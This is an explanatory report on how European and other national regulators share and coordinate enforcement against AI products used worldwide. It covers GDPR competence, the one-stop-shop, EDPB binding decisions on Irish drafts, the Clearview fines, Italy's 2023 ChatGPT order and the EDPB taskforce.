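# How National Regulators Coordinate Enforcement Against AI Systems Used Worldwide

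## National authorities and AI products used in every country

AI companies offer the same products in most countries, but the bodies that can order changes to those products, or punish a company for refusing, are mostly national. They include data protection authorities, online safety regulators and consumer agencies. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Meta (Meta AI), xAI (Grok) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (whose app has the same name) each run a chatbot on their own servers. People almost everywhere can use these chatbots from the day of release, unless the company withholds them from some country. The company can also change its chatbot for everyone at once by retraining the model or adding a filter. If the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are open to download, however, anyone can keep running an old copy.

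Lawyers call an authority's legal power to handle a case its competence, and this power usually ends at the country's border. Most of the recorded cases come from the European Union, under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 55 of the GDPR makes each national data protection authority competent on the territory of its own country. An order from the Italian authority therefore protects people in Italy, but whether it changes anything for people in Spain or Brazil depends largely on what the company finds convenient.

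Many national authorities can therefore act against a single AI product. By late January 2026, governments or regulators in at least eight countries had acted against xAI and the social network X over sexualised images that Grok had produced, according to Jahangir's *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (2026). They acted under different laws, with different powers and timetables.

### What an authority can do, and what it needs

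A data protection authority starts an investigation by asking for information. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, it can audit a company, enter its premises to inspect equipment, and order it to hand over any information the authority needs. A company with an office in the country has to take such an order seriously because inspectors can visit. If a company abroad ignores the order, the authority needs help from its counterpart in the company's own country.

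Authorities rarely use their investigative powers to help foreign counterparts. *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation* (Kastlová, 2026) drew on answers from 18 data protection authorities in the European Economic Area and in countries whose data protection the EU recognises as adequate. Most could in theory use their investigative powers for a foreign counterpart, but none had ever done so outside GDPR cooperation within Europe. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency in the country where most leading AI companies are based, may assist a foreign authority only if the conduct is substantially similar to conduct forbidden by the laws the FTC enforces. This similarity requirement is a real obstacle for duties particular to European law. If the requirement is met, the FTC then weighs reciprocity, the American public interest and the number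 of people at risk. Joint work is still possible between authorities that want it, and the British and Canadian authorities investigated the genetic-testing company 23andMe together in 2024 and 2025.

An authority may also order a company to bring its use of data into line with the law "in a specified manner and within a specified period", or to erase data. Regulators cannot retrain a model themselves, so they rely on the company to comply because of the consequences of refusing. To limit the change to one country, the company must also be able to tell that country's residents from everyone else. Clearview AI, an American company that has scraped billions of photographs from the internet for a face-search tool it sells to police, maintained that it could not. Its former chief executive argued that nobody can tell from a public photo whether a person is French, so nobody can delete the French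 from the database. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian newsrooms, contrasts this with Clearview's claim to the Hamburg authority that it had deleted certain data. If Clearview's argument is sound, though, a national order must lead either to a worldwide change or to no change.

Restricting the service is the only measure a country can carry out without the company's help. Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access once X had introduced further safety measures, as Jahangir reports. Such a block requires legal power over the country's own network operators. The GDPR lets authorities impose a "temporary or definitive limitation", including a ban, but this power is weaker because it binds the company that processes the data. It therefore depends on that company's obedience unless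 national law adds further powers. A block also deprives the country's own users of the product.

A regulator can collect a fine only if it can reach the company's money, and Clearview is again the clearest example. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million and added four orders with penalties for non-compliance, according to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The Dutch authority also found that Clearview had never appointed an EU representative, as the GDPR requires of such companies. Clearview's chief legal officer told Biometric Update that the company had no place of business and no customers in the EU, and that the decision was "unenforceable". The outcome so far is consistent with that last claim. By April 2025 European authorities had imposed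 roughly €100 million in penalties on Clearview, and Solomon found that it had paid none of it. Greece's consulate in New York had tried to deliver the notice of a €20 million fine, but nobody came to receive it. No treaty obliges an American court to collect such a fine, and a Greek official conceded that the authority had never expected the money and had instead meant to "name and shame" the company.

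Regulators who cannot reach a company can act against its customers or directors instead. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they risked heavy penalties for using Clearview's tool, and looked into whether the company's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company that could lead to jail for its executives, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

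Clearview is an extreme case because it says it wants no European customers, whereas a chatbot provider usually wants millions of them and has something to lose from a ban. Still, the case shows that jurisdiction does not guarantee enforcement, since several European authorities were competent to judge Clearview but none could make it comply.

Enforcement depends heavily on whether a company has an establishment in the authority's country, meaning a lasting presence, such as an office or a subsidiary, through which it does real business. An establishment gives the authority somebody to write to, premises to enter and assets to seize. Under the EU's GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment also takes the lead in its cross-border cases. The main establishment is the place in the EU where the company has its central administration, or where it takes its decisions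 about data and has them carried out. A company's choice of location for its European headquarters therefore also determines its lead authority. Critics call this forum shopping when the company chooses the location to get a particular authority.

### Three ways to allocate a case

When one product affects people in thirty countries, the law can let the authority in each country act, give the lead to the authority in the company's home country, or assign the case to a central body. European law uses all three approaches, sometimes in the same statute.

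The argument for letting every national authority act is that enforcement is faster and doesn't depend on any one of them. An authority that sees harm in its own country can act without waiting for another to agree. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, rates the institutional resilience of the EU's AI Act as adequate, partly because there are 27 or more national authorities and others may compensate if one fails. Belgium's data protection authority made a similar argument in its long litigation against Facebook, saying that enforcement is stronger when many authorities can act.

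Having several authorities provides little backup, however, if countries have not designated them. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, reports that EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact under the Act. In March 2026, the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 countries. Having many authorities can also burden companies. Before the GDPR, a firm active across Europe had to follow each country's version of the rules and deal with every national authority at the same time. In the Facebook case, Advocate General Michal Bobek, an independent adviser to the EU's highest court, called this "costly, burdensome and time-consuming" (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-645/19*, 2021). De Gregorio and Vicinanza, in *The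 Enforcement of European Digital Regulation*, acknowledge that overlapping authorities bring different perspectives to a problem, but object that they also require coordination, risk contradictory outcomes, and create an unpredictable environment for business.

The GDPR handles cross-border cases through a system called the one-stop-shop. The data protection authority in the country of a company's main establishment becomes the lead authority and the company's only official contact for cross-border matters. The other authorities involved, called concerned authorities, may object to its draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board settles any disputes they cannot resolve. The European Commission had promised businesses "one single supervisory authority, not 28". The company gets one decision, and residents of all member states get, at least in principle, the same protection.

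Critics fear that the home authority will not act. After Bobek's opinion in 2021, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned that some authorities lack the staff and money to lead, and that some governments have courted technology companies and may not be eager to strengthen their regulator. The lead authority then becomes a "nest" that shelters companies from other countries' regulators. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2021) called this a bottleneck, because one authority's inactivity puts the rights of people all over Europe at risk. Bobek accepted that these concerns were valid but thought it was too early to judge, since the GDPR was "still in its infancy". He added that if the one-stop-shop later proved to fail people, the whole system would be ripe for revision. The GDPR has now applied for eight years, which should be long enough to judge it.

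Giving enforcement to a central EU body avoids having to choose between 27 national authorities and a single one. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission alone supervises how the very largest platforms and search engines handle systemic risks, and it can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains. The AI Act puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of enforcing the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The official reason, given in the European Commission's *Recital 162*, is to make the best use of expertise and synergies at Union level. This is reasonable, because few people can test a frontier model and 27 countries would otherwise compete to hire them.

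A central body can also be a bottleneck. De Gregorio and Demková (2025), in *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook*, doubt whether the Commission can manage a growing supervisory burden, and they warn that it may sideline national authorities that know local conditions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that even with centralised enforcement, the AI Office still needs national authorities for coercive measures on national territory.

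Each of these arrangements allocates cases within one law, so a company with a lead authority for data protection can still face other regulators under other laws. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, for example, fined Google €100 million over cookies. It did not need to wait for Google's lead authority because it relied on the French version of the EU's separate rules on electronic communications, which the one-stop-shop does not cover.

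### The authorities and their laws

The same few bodies turn up in most of the AI cases since 2018.

| Authority | Law | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Commission (DPC), Ireland | GDPR | Lead authority for OpenAI, Meta, X and many other technology companies |
| Garante, Italy | GDPR | Data protection authority that acted early against ChatGPT and DeepSeek |
| European Data Protection Board (EDPB) | GDPR | Settles disputes between national authorities and issues opinions |
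| European Commission | DSA | Supervises the largest platforms and search engines |
| AI Office, part of the Commission | AI Act | Supervises general-purpose AI models and some systems built on them |
| Market surveillance authorities, one or more per EU country | AI Act | Check most other AI systems; can restrict or withdraw them |
| Ofcom, United Kingdom | Online Safety Act | Supervises online services, including X |
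| eSafety Commissioner, Australia | Online Safety Act (Australian) | Demands information and the removal of harmful content |
| Privacy Commissioner, Canada | Federal privacy law | Investigates companies' use of personal data |
| FTC, United States | Federal consumer protection law | Acts against unfair and deceptive practices |
| State attorneys general, United States | State law | Each may sue on behalf of the state's own residents |

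### What data protection cases can show about AI safety

Most of the enforcement record comes from the GDPR, which protects personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. An authority can use it to act on a chatbot if, for example, the provider trains the model on people's posts without a valid legal ground, or the model falsely says that a named man committed a crime. The GDPR doesn't cover a model that helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers, or one that escapes its developer's controls, unless personal data are involved.

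The AI Act covers dangers of that kind. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and assess their "systemic risks". The AI Office may request documents and run its own evaluations, but there are few examples of enforcement so far. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such laws, the Office's exclusive competence and enforcement powers, as amended in July 2026, took effect on 2 August 2026. They have been in force for four months, compared with eight years for the GDPR.

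The data protection cases are therefore good evidence about procedure, including how long authorities take to agree, whether companies obey, and what happens when a case changes hands. They are much weaker evidence about safety rules, partly because of geography. If the Italian authority stops a chatbot from using Italians' data, Italians benefit even if the service continues unchanged in France. But if a model can help plan a cyberattack, blocking it in Italy does not protect an Italian hospital from an attacker in another country. Local restrictions do very little against this kind of risk, which has to be addressed by changing the model itself.

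### Four tests of enforcement

The simplest test is the time from release to the first effective measure. Release is when the product or feature reaches users in the place concerned, and an effective measure is an action by any authority that changes the product or people's access to it. Opening an inquiry does not count, nor does imposing a fine that is never paid.

After a regulator acts, a company may change the model for everyone, switch off a feature in one country or across the EU, or leave a market without changing the product. The regulator may call any of these a success in a press release, but they differ greatly in how much they benefit people outside its country.

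A decision should also survive in court. Companies usually appeal large fines, and judges may annul a fine years later, perhaps long after the company has changed the product. Such a case did some good for users, but it weakens the authority's position against the next company.

The last test is whether any authority could still judge the conduct. A case can move to another country's regulator when the company opens an office there, or end in an agreement under which the company changes its product and no regulator makes a finding. This may serve users well. But if no authority ever rules on whether the original release was lawful, other providers have no decision to guide them when they plan a similar release.

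## How a lead authority decides and how other authorities overrule it

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead authority for OpenAI, Meta and X, would normally draft any GDPR decision against one of their chatbots, and the other authorities could then dispute the draft. None of the ten disputes that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settled by vote between 2020 and mid-2026 was about an AI model, so the evidence comes from cases about older products. The DPC's case against WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, is a useful example because it went through nearly every stage. It began in 2018, led to a €225 million fine in 2021, and was still before the EU courts in 2026.

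### From complaint to draft decision

People can complain to the data protection authority in their own country, wherever the company is. The authorities then use a shared database to agree on which of them leads and which others the case concerns. They ran 1,173 of these procedures in 2025, according to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). If they disagree about where the company has its main establishment, the EDPB can decide under Article 65 of the GDPR.

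WhatsApp's European company is Irish, so the DPC was the lead authority. It had received complaints from both users and non-users of WhatsApp. In December 2018 it opened a general investigation on its own initiative into whether WhatsApp met its duty to tell people what it did with their data, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026).

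The lead authority runs the investigation. Article 60 requires it to share relevant information with the other authorities, seek consensus with them, and send them a draft decision "without delay". The article sets no specific deadline for the draft, although a new EU regulation will add deadlines. The DPC circulated its WhatsApp draft in December 2020, two years after opening the investigation.

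Other authorities can object only after the lead authority circulates a draft decision. Until then, they can offer information and press for progress, but they can't outvote the lead authority. Their only other option is the urgency procedure in Article 66, which lets them take temporary measures in their own countries.

### What counts as an objection

The other authorities have four weeks to respond to a draft. If none of them objects in that time, the law treats them all as agreeing, and the decision binds them.

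An objection counts only if it is "relevant and reasoned" as defined in Article 4(24). It must concern whether the company broke the GDPR or whether the lead authority's planned action complies with it. It must also show clearly how significant a risk the draft decision poses to people's rights and freedoms or, where applicable, to the free flow of personal data within the EU. An authority that thinks a fine is too low therefore has to explain what harm would follow, for example that the company would have no reason to stop.

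An objection can also concern something missing from the draft. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts that hear such cases, reasoned in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025) that if the lead authority never examined some aspect of a case, nobody can know whether the company broke the law there. Under the ruling, a concerned authority may object to the scope of an investigation, for example because it left a practice unexamined, but not to how the lead authority used its powers to gather evidence.

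If the lead authority accepts an objection, it sends the other authorities a revised draft, and they have two weeks to respond. This can happen more than once. The lead authority can also investigate further before it sends another draft, as the French authority did in one case. If the lead authority rejects an objection, or considers it irrelevant or poorly reasoned, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB, even if only one authority objected.

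### The vote and the final decision

The EDPB first checks whether each objection passes the test in Article 4(24). If one fails, the EDPB takes no position on its substance. It then has one month to decide the remaining points by a two-thirds majority of its members, and its chair can extend this by another month if the case is complex. If the members miss that deadline, they have two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, and the chair's vote breaks a tie.

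On paper, then, a dispute can last at most about two and a half months. But the first month starts only after the EDPB's chair and the national authority agree that the file is complete, as the EDPB (2026) explained in its most recent binding decision. The translations and the hearing of the parties come before that.

Several authorities objected to the DPC's draft decision on WhatsApp, and the EDPB ruled on 28 July 2021. According to *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions* (Pingen, 2026), the EDPB told the DPC to find additional infringements and raise the fines. The DPC also had to treat the output of "lossy hashing", a technique for turning data into shortened codes, as personal data.

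After a vote like this, the lead authority has one month to adopt its final decision. The DPC issued its decision against WhatsApp in August 2021 and imposed fines totalling €225 million. The company receives a national decision with the EDPB's ruling attached and can appeal in the national courts. If a complaint is dismissed, the authority that first received it issues the decision instead, so the complainant can appeal at home.

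The investigation and drafting in WhatsApp's case took two years, and the other authorities had no right to object during that time. The disagreement then added about eight months.

### The disputes and their fines

The EDPB adopted nine decisions on disputed drafts between November 2020 and August 2023. Eight of the drafts came from Ireland, and one, about the hotel group Accor, came from France. The table covers the main Irish disputes. The proposed amounts are the ranges in the DPC's drafts, as press and legal commentators reported them.

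| Case and date of the EDPB's decision | DPC's proposed fine | Final fine | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, handling of a data breach (November 2020) | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 | Higher fine |
| WhatsApp, information for users and non-users (July 2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million | More infringements and a higher fine |
| Instagram, children's data (July 2022) | A fine; the dispute was mainly over the legal ground | €405 million | An added infringement |
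| Facebook, behavioural advertising (December 2022) | €28–36 million | €210 million | Meta's legal ground rejected, and a higher fine |
| Meta, transfers of Facebook data to the US (April 2023) | None | €1.2 billion | A fine added |
| TikTok, children's data (August 2023) | A fine; the dispute was mainly over the infringements | €345 million | An added infringement |

The fine rose after the dispute in every case where the amounts are comparable. WhatsApp's final fine was at least 4.5 times the DPC's original range, and Facebook's advertising fine was about six to seven times what the DPC had proposed.

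The advertising dispute began with complaints that people in Belgium, Germany and Austria made in 2018, as McCann FitzGerald's *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System* recounts. Meta argued that personalised advertising was part of its contract with users, so it did not need their consent. In its draft decision, the DPC accepted that Meta could rely on the contract, but several other authorities objected and the EDPB sided with them. In parallel decisions, the DPC fined Instagram €180 million over its advertising and WhatsApp €5.5 million over its use of data to improve the service.

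In the case on transfers to the US, the DPC proposed ordering Meta to suspend the transfers but not fining it. Other authorities wanted a penalty for what Meta had already done. The EDPB agreed, and Meta received the largest fine in the table.

The table includes only drafts that drew objections, so it leaves out every Irish draft that the other authorities found strict enough and isn't a fair sample of the DPC's work. It does show that other authorities can overrule the lead authority's reading of the law once a case reaches the draft stage. A company that places its headquarters in Dublin therefore determines who investigates it and who controls the timetable, but it can't rely on the DPC's view prevailing.

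### Can the EDPB order a new investigation?

In the three advertising and service-improvement cases of December 2022, the EDPB also told the DPC to investigate parts of Meta's data processing that it had not examined and then write new draft decisions. The DPC adopted final decisions on the matters it had already investigated but asked the General Court to annul the instruction to investigate further, arguing that the EDPB had no power to give it.

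The DPC argued mainly that, because the GDPR describes an objection as one "to a draft decision", the EDPB could rule only on what the draft contained. The Court rejected this on 29 January 2025, since an objection can concern a gap in the draft and the EDPB has to deal with everything in a valid objection. The ruling seems right, because otherwise a lead authority could protect a company from the other authorities by leaving the most awkward question out of its draft.

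The DPC also argued that repeated investigations would defeat the purpose of the one-stop-shop, which is meant to spare companies and complainants needless cost. The judges replied that simplifying procedures cannot take precedence over the fundamental right to data protection. They added that a lead authority can avoid the extra cost by examining every relevant aspect from the start.

The DPC thought national courts were better placed than the EDPB to decide how far an investigation should go. The Court accepted that a national court could step in if the EDPB had no such power, but pointed out that this might not be easy for a complainant living in another country. In any case, the GDPR gives the EDPB the task of resolving persistent disagreements between authorities.

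The DPC's last argument was that such an order interfered with its independence, including its freedom to decide which cases come first. The judges saw no conflict with independence, because the EDPB's member authorities are independent too, but they gave the DPC much of what it wanted on priorities. A lead authority that receives such an order does not have to carry it out without delay or put it ahead of its other work. Only an urgent binding decision under Article 66 can make it reorder its priorities.

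The Court dismissed the DPC's case in full, and the EDPB lists the litigation as closed. The Court confirmed that the EDPB can decide what the lead authority must investigate, but the EDPB can decide when only under the urgency procedure, which limits this power. If a chatbot's provider replaces the underlying model every few months, an investigation with no set date may come too late to affect the product that prompted it.

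### Can a company challenge the EDPB directly?

WhatsApp contested its fine in the Irish courts and asked the General Court to annul the EDPB decision that had led to the increase. In December 2022 the General Court refused to hear the annulment case. It reasoned that the EDPB's decision was only an intermediate step, and that WhatsApp could challenge the DPC's final decision in Ireland.

The Court of Justice, the higher of the two courts, overturned that ruling on 10 February 2026. A measure can be challenged if it comes from an EU body and is meant to have legal effects on others. The EDPB's decision met this condition because it bound the DPC and every other authority involved. It was also the EDPB's final position on the questions before it, so the judges did not treat it as an intermediate step.

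WhatsApp also had to show that the EDPB's decision was of "direct concern" to it. The EDPB had addressed the decision to the authorities, and nobody could enforce it against WhatsApp itself. The Court still found direct concern, as Pingen explains, because the DPC had no discretion to depart from the EDPB's findings. The decision therefore changed WhatsApp's legal position as soon as the EDPB issued it, even though an appeal was available in Ireland.

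The judgment fixes a problem for companies. Under the earlier ruling, WhatsApp would have had to defend itself before an Irish court against findings that the DPC had no power to change, and a national court can't annul an EU body's act. But one fine can now lead to two sets of proceedings, one in Ireland and one in Luxembourg. The Court of Justice sent the question of whether WhatsApp had broken the GDPR back to the General Court, more than seven years after the DPC opened its investigation.

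Judging by the EDPB's list of its litigation, Meta's companies and TikTok have asked the EU courts to annul seven of the nine binding decisions adopted between 2020 and 2023. By early 2026, the General Court had not ruled on the merits of any of the seven.

### Two years without a binding decision

After the TikTok decision of August 2023, the EDPB settled no dispute over a draft decision for almost three years. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* notes that 2025 was the second year in a row without a binding decision under Article 65 or Article 66. Meanwhile, the authorities registered 414 cross-border cases in 2025, up from 350 in 2024, and started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, up from 982. They adopted 572 final decisions.

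The EDPB sees the absence of binding decisions as "progress in building consensus and cooperation". A competing explanation is that few contested cases reached a draft decision that other authorities could object to.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain two years in a row without a dispute. The EDPB settled seven disputes from 2020 to 2023, if the three related decisions of December 2022 count as one. If disputes arose at random at that rate, two consecutive years would pass without one about 3% of the time. This estimate is rough because drafts tend to come in batches.

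The best evidence for the EDPB's reading is a series of large Irish decisions that other authorities did not dispute. In 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined LinkedIn €310 million over its advertising, and fined Meta €91 million and €251 million over security failures. It reported no objections in any of the three cases. In April 2025 it concluded its inquiry into TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China with a €530 million fine, and the other authorities again agreed, according to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025*. Two years earlier, the authorities had disagreed over whether to impose any fine in a case about transfers to the US.

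Some of this agreement probably came from the earlier votes. Once the EDPB had rejected Meta's legal ground for advertising and insisted on a fine for unlawful transfers, the DPC knew which drafts would fail and could write later ones accordingly. The authorities can also settle a question before anyone drafts a decision, as they did with the EDPB's opinion on AI models in December 2024. Both routes to consensus are most useful where the EDPB has already given an answer.

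The rival explanation is also partly right, because there were few large decisions. Eight of the nine earlier disputes were over the Data Protection Commission's cases, but in 2025 it concluded only four large-scale inquiries with final decisions. Three were about Irish public bodies: a government department, an education board and a university. Only the fourth, about TikTok, involved a major company and gave other countries' authorities a real occasion for a new dispute.

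The 1,299 procedures do little to weaken this explanation, since many are small. The DPC notified 163 amicable resolutions through Article 60 in 2025, up from 115 the year before. In an amicable resolution, the complainant and the company settle, which leaves the other authorities little to object to. If the EDPB's register counts these settlements as final decisions, they make up more than a quarter of the 572. Complaints are also increasing. New cases at the DPC rose by 45% in 2025, and many complainants had used AI to write to it.

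Large cases take years to decide. In September 2026 the DPC fined Google more than €400 million over complaints dating back to 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). At that pace, complaints about the chatbots of 2023 would not produce a decision until the early 2030s. The DPC opened an inquiry in 2025 into X's use of Europeans' data to train AI models, so a draft decision on that subject may come sooner. Until one does, the calm of 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence that the authorities agree on AI.

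### The dispute of 2026

After a quiet period, the EDPB adopted a binding decision on 28 May 2026 about cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept tracking. The privacy group noyb had complained on behalf of an individual about the banners of VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster. It lodged the complaint in Austria in August 2021, and the Austrian authority passed it to Belgium in June 2023 (EDPB, 2026).

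The Belgian authority proposed to dismiss the complaint as an abuse of the right to complain. The complainant had been a trainee at noyb when the group began planning the complaint, and the Belgians suspected that noyb had instructed the complainant rather than the other way round. A Brussels court had already found an abuse in a similar noyb case. The Austrian authority objected. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *European data protection authorities ask the Belgian DPA to investigate a complaint* (2026) shows that each authority felt bound by its own country's courts. Neither could therefore accept the other's position, and more discussion would not have helped because the conflict was between their courts.

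The EU members of the EDPB voted 22 to two for the binding decision, with three abstentions, according to the board's published minutes (EDPB, 2026). They found no proof of abuse and told the Belgian authority to examine the complaint properly and submit a new draft. The Belgian authority formally agreed to do so on 9 July 2026. Nearly five years after the complaint, no authority had decided whether VRT's banners were lawful. The other authorities can object again to the new draft.

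The official time limit covered only the last two months of this eight-month dispute. Austria objected on 22 September 2025, and Belgium announced on 17 October that it would not follow the objection. The file was not complete until 31 March 2026. The EDPB then took the two months it was allowed and met its deadline.

All of this began in 2025, a year for which the EDPB counted no binding decisions. The Belgian Data Protection Authority adds that Austria had objected to three of its drafts, and that two of the disputes ended only because the complainants withdrew. The number of binding decisions is therefore a poor measure of how often authorities disagree, since there were at least three formal objections that year and only one ever led to a vote.

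The EDPB could settle much of the argument by publishing, for each lead authority and each year, how many drafts the authority circulated against large companies, how many relevant and reasoned objections they drew, and how each objection ended. If consensus is growing, the number of such drafts should hold steady or rise while objections per draft fall. If contested cases are stuck in investigation, the drafts should be few, and those on new legal questions should draw about as many objections as before. Comparing the lead authority's first proposal with its final decision would also show how often the other authorities won the changes they wanted before any formal objection.

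The authorities file their objections through the shared database, so the EDPB should be able to count them. The cooperation figures in its annual report cover procedures and final decisions but not objections.

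## Parallel national action when a provider has no lead authority

The one-stop-shop covers only companies with an establishment in the EU. Under Article 3(2) of the GDPR, a company without one must still follow the regulation if it offers its service to people in the EU. Because it has no main establishment, it has no lead authority, and every national authority is fully competent on its own territory. None of them has to circulate a draft decision or wait for the others to object. The company must appoint a representative in the EU, but the representative mostly handles correspondence, and appointing one doesn't create a lead authority.

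When a provider has no lead authority, authorities in 30 European countries can each open a case about the same product. OpenAI had no lead authority until February 2024, and DeepSeek had none when its chatbot reached Europe in January 2025. Clearview AI has always said that it has no place of business in the EU. The authorities had much the same legal powers over all three companies, but the companies reacted very differently.

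### Italy's order against ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' credit cards. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante opened an investigation after press reports of the bug and soon had wider concerns. OpenAI had not properly told people that it was training models on their data, and it seemed to have no legal ground for doing so. ChatGPT also gave out false information about people. OpenAI meant it for users aged 13 and over, but nothing stopped younger children from using it.

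The Garante's president signed an emergency order alone on 30 March, and the full board ratified it on 8 April. The order temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante used its ordinary powers under Article 58 and did not need the urgency procedure, because there was no lead authority to wait for. A chatbot can't answer without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy. It also told the Garante it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

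The order came 120 days after ChatGPT's release. That was much faster than the DPC's draft decision on WhatsApp, but a temporary order needs far less proof than a fine.

OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting, and its managers spoke to the Garante's board by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists these conditions and two others with later deadlines. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy.

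| Condition | Who had to benefit | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| A notice explaining how it trains models on personal data | Everyone whose data it used | Published a privacy policy on training |
| A way to object to training on data obtained from third parties | At least people connecting from Italy | A form for European users |
| Correction of false output about a person, or deletion if correction is impossible | At least people connecting from Italy | Deletion through the same form; still researching correction |
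| A link to the notice before registration | Users connecting from Italy | Links on the home, login and registration pages |
| A legal ground for training other than a contract with the user | No geographical limit | Chose "legitimate interest" |
| A way for users to opt out of training on their own chats | At least users connecting from Italy | An opt-out form, linked from its terms and privacy policy |
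| An age gate | Users connecting from Italy | New users give a date of birth; existing users declare their age |

The words "at least" allowed OpenAI to offer the objection form and the training opt-out only in Italy, but it offered the form across Europe. It linked the opt-out from its general terms of service, so the opt-out probably reached people outside Europe too. It is less clear whether the age gate applied outside Italy, since the Garante required it only there.

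People in Spain and France benefited from an Italian order, possibly because an existing form takes little work to extend to other countries. But none of the order's seven conditions required OpenAI to retrain the model. The Garante even allowed OpenAI to delete data if correcting it proved technically impossible.

OpenAI was slower to satisfy the Garante on the two remaining conditions. The first was an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante in advance. In May OpenAI placed newspaper notices and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, without asking the Garante first. The Garante objected strongly, and in June it said OpenAI's further plans fell below expectations. The second condition was a plan for real age verification, since anyone can type in a false date of birth. OpenAI sent a list of options in May and chose a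 supplier, Yoti, in September. One of Yoti's methods estimates a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years.

Those two tasks were harder than publishing a notice, which explains some of the delay. ChatGPT was also back online by then, so the Garante had lost its best means of pressure unless it was willing to reimpose the block. It later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

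### The taskforce and the other investigations

Other authorities opened cases within weeks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists investigations by authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states. The Polish case began with a complaint from Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher about whom ChatGPT had invented biographical details. The French authority received at least five complaints.

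Spain raised the matter at the EDPB, which launched a ChatGPT taskforce on 13 April 2023, according to Access Partnership's *EDPB Empowers Watchdog Status with ChatGPT Task Force*. Under the taskforce's mandate, set out in the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), the authorities were to exchange information about their cases, coordinate their public statements, and quickly identify the issues that needed a common approach.

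The taskforce had no power to fine OpenAI, order changes, or make any national authority adopt a common position. The authorities also could not settle disagreements by the usual vote, because there was no draft decision from a lead authority to vote on. They did agree on a common questionnaire for OpenAI, so the company did not have to answer different questions in each country.

In May 2024, thirteen months after its launch, the taskforce published "preliminary views", which Hayes (2024) summarises in *AI, ChatGPT And The EDPB*. The taskforce said that OpenAI might be able to rely on legitimate interest to train on scraped data, but would have to prove that its safeguards worked. These could include leaving out sources such as public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. OpenAI could not use its terms of service to make users responsible for complying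 with the GDPR. It also had to warn users that ChatGPT's answers might be made up, but this warning did not satisfy the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

That last view could matter a great deal, since every language model sometimes makes false statements about people. But the taskforce did not say what would satisfy the requirement. The EDPB added that the report "does not prejudge the analysis" of any authority in its own investigation, as quoted in TechRadar's *EU ChatGPT Taskforce*.

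According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, by March 2026 the Garante was the only European authority to have published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. Shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of another authority had said its own decision on OpenAI was ready and about to be published.

In the ten months before OpenAI gained a lead authority in February 2024, every national authority had full power to act against it, but only Italy had made it change anything. One likely reason is that Italy's order had already won the most obvious improvements for all Europeans, so a second order would have achieved less. The taskforce may also have given authorities a reason to wait for a common position. OpenAI gained its lead authority through a new Irish subsidiary, which may explain much of the inaction after that.

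On 11 February 2025, less than two weeks after Italy acted against DeepSeek, the EDPB widened the taskforce's remit to cover AI enforcement in general. The minutes, *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), show that members also wanted a "quick response team" for urgent and sensitive matters. The team was to coordinate the authorities "without entailing any limitation" on their powers. It could therefore help them act at the same time, but each authority could still refuse to act or take a different approach.

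### Canada's joint investigation

Canada has separate regulators for its federal and provincial privacy laws, so a chatbot provider there also answers to several authorities. On 4 April 2023, five days after the Italian order, the federal Privacy Commissioner announced an investigation of OpenAI. The commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined it, and the four published their findings on 6 May 2026, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*.

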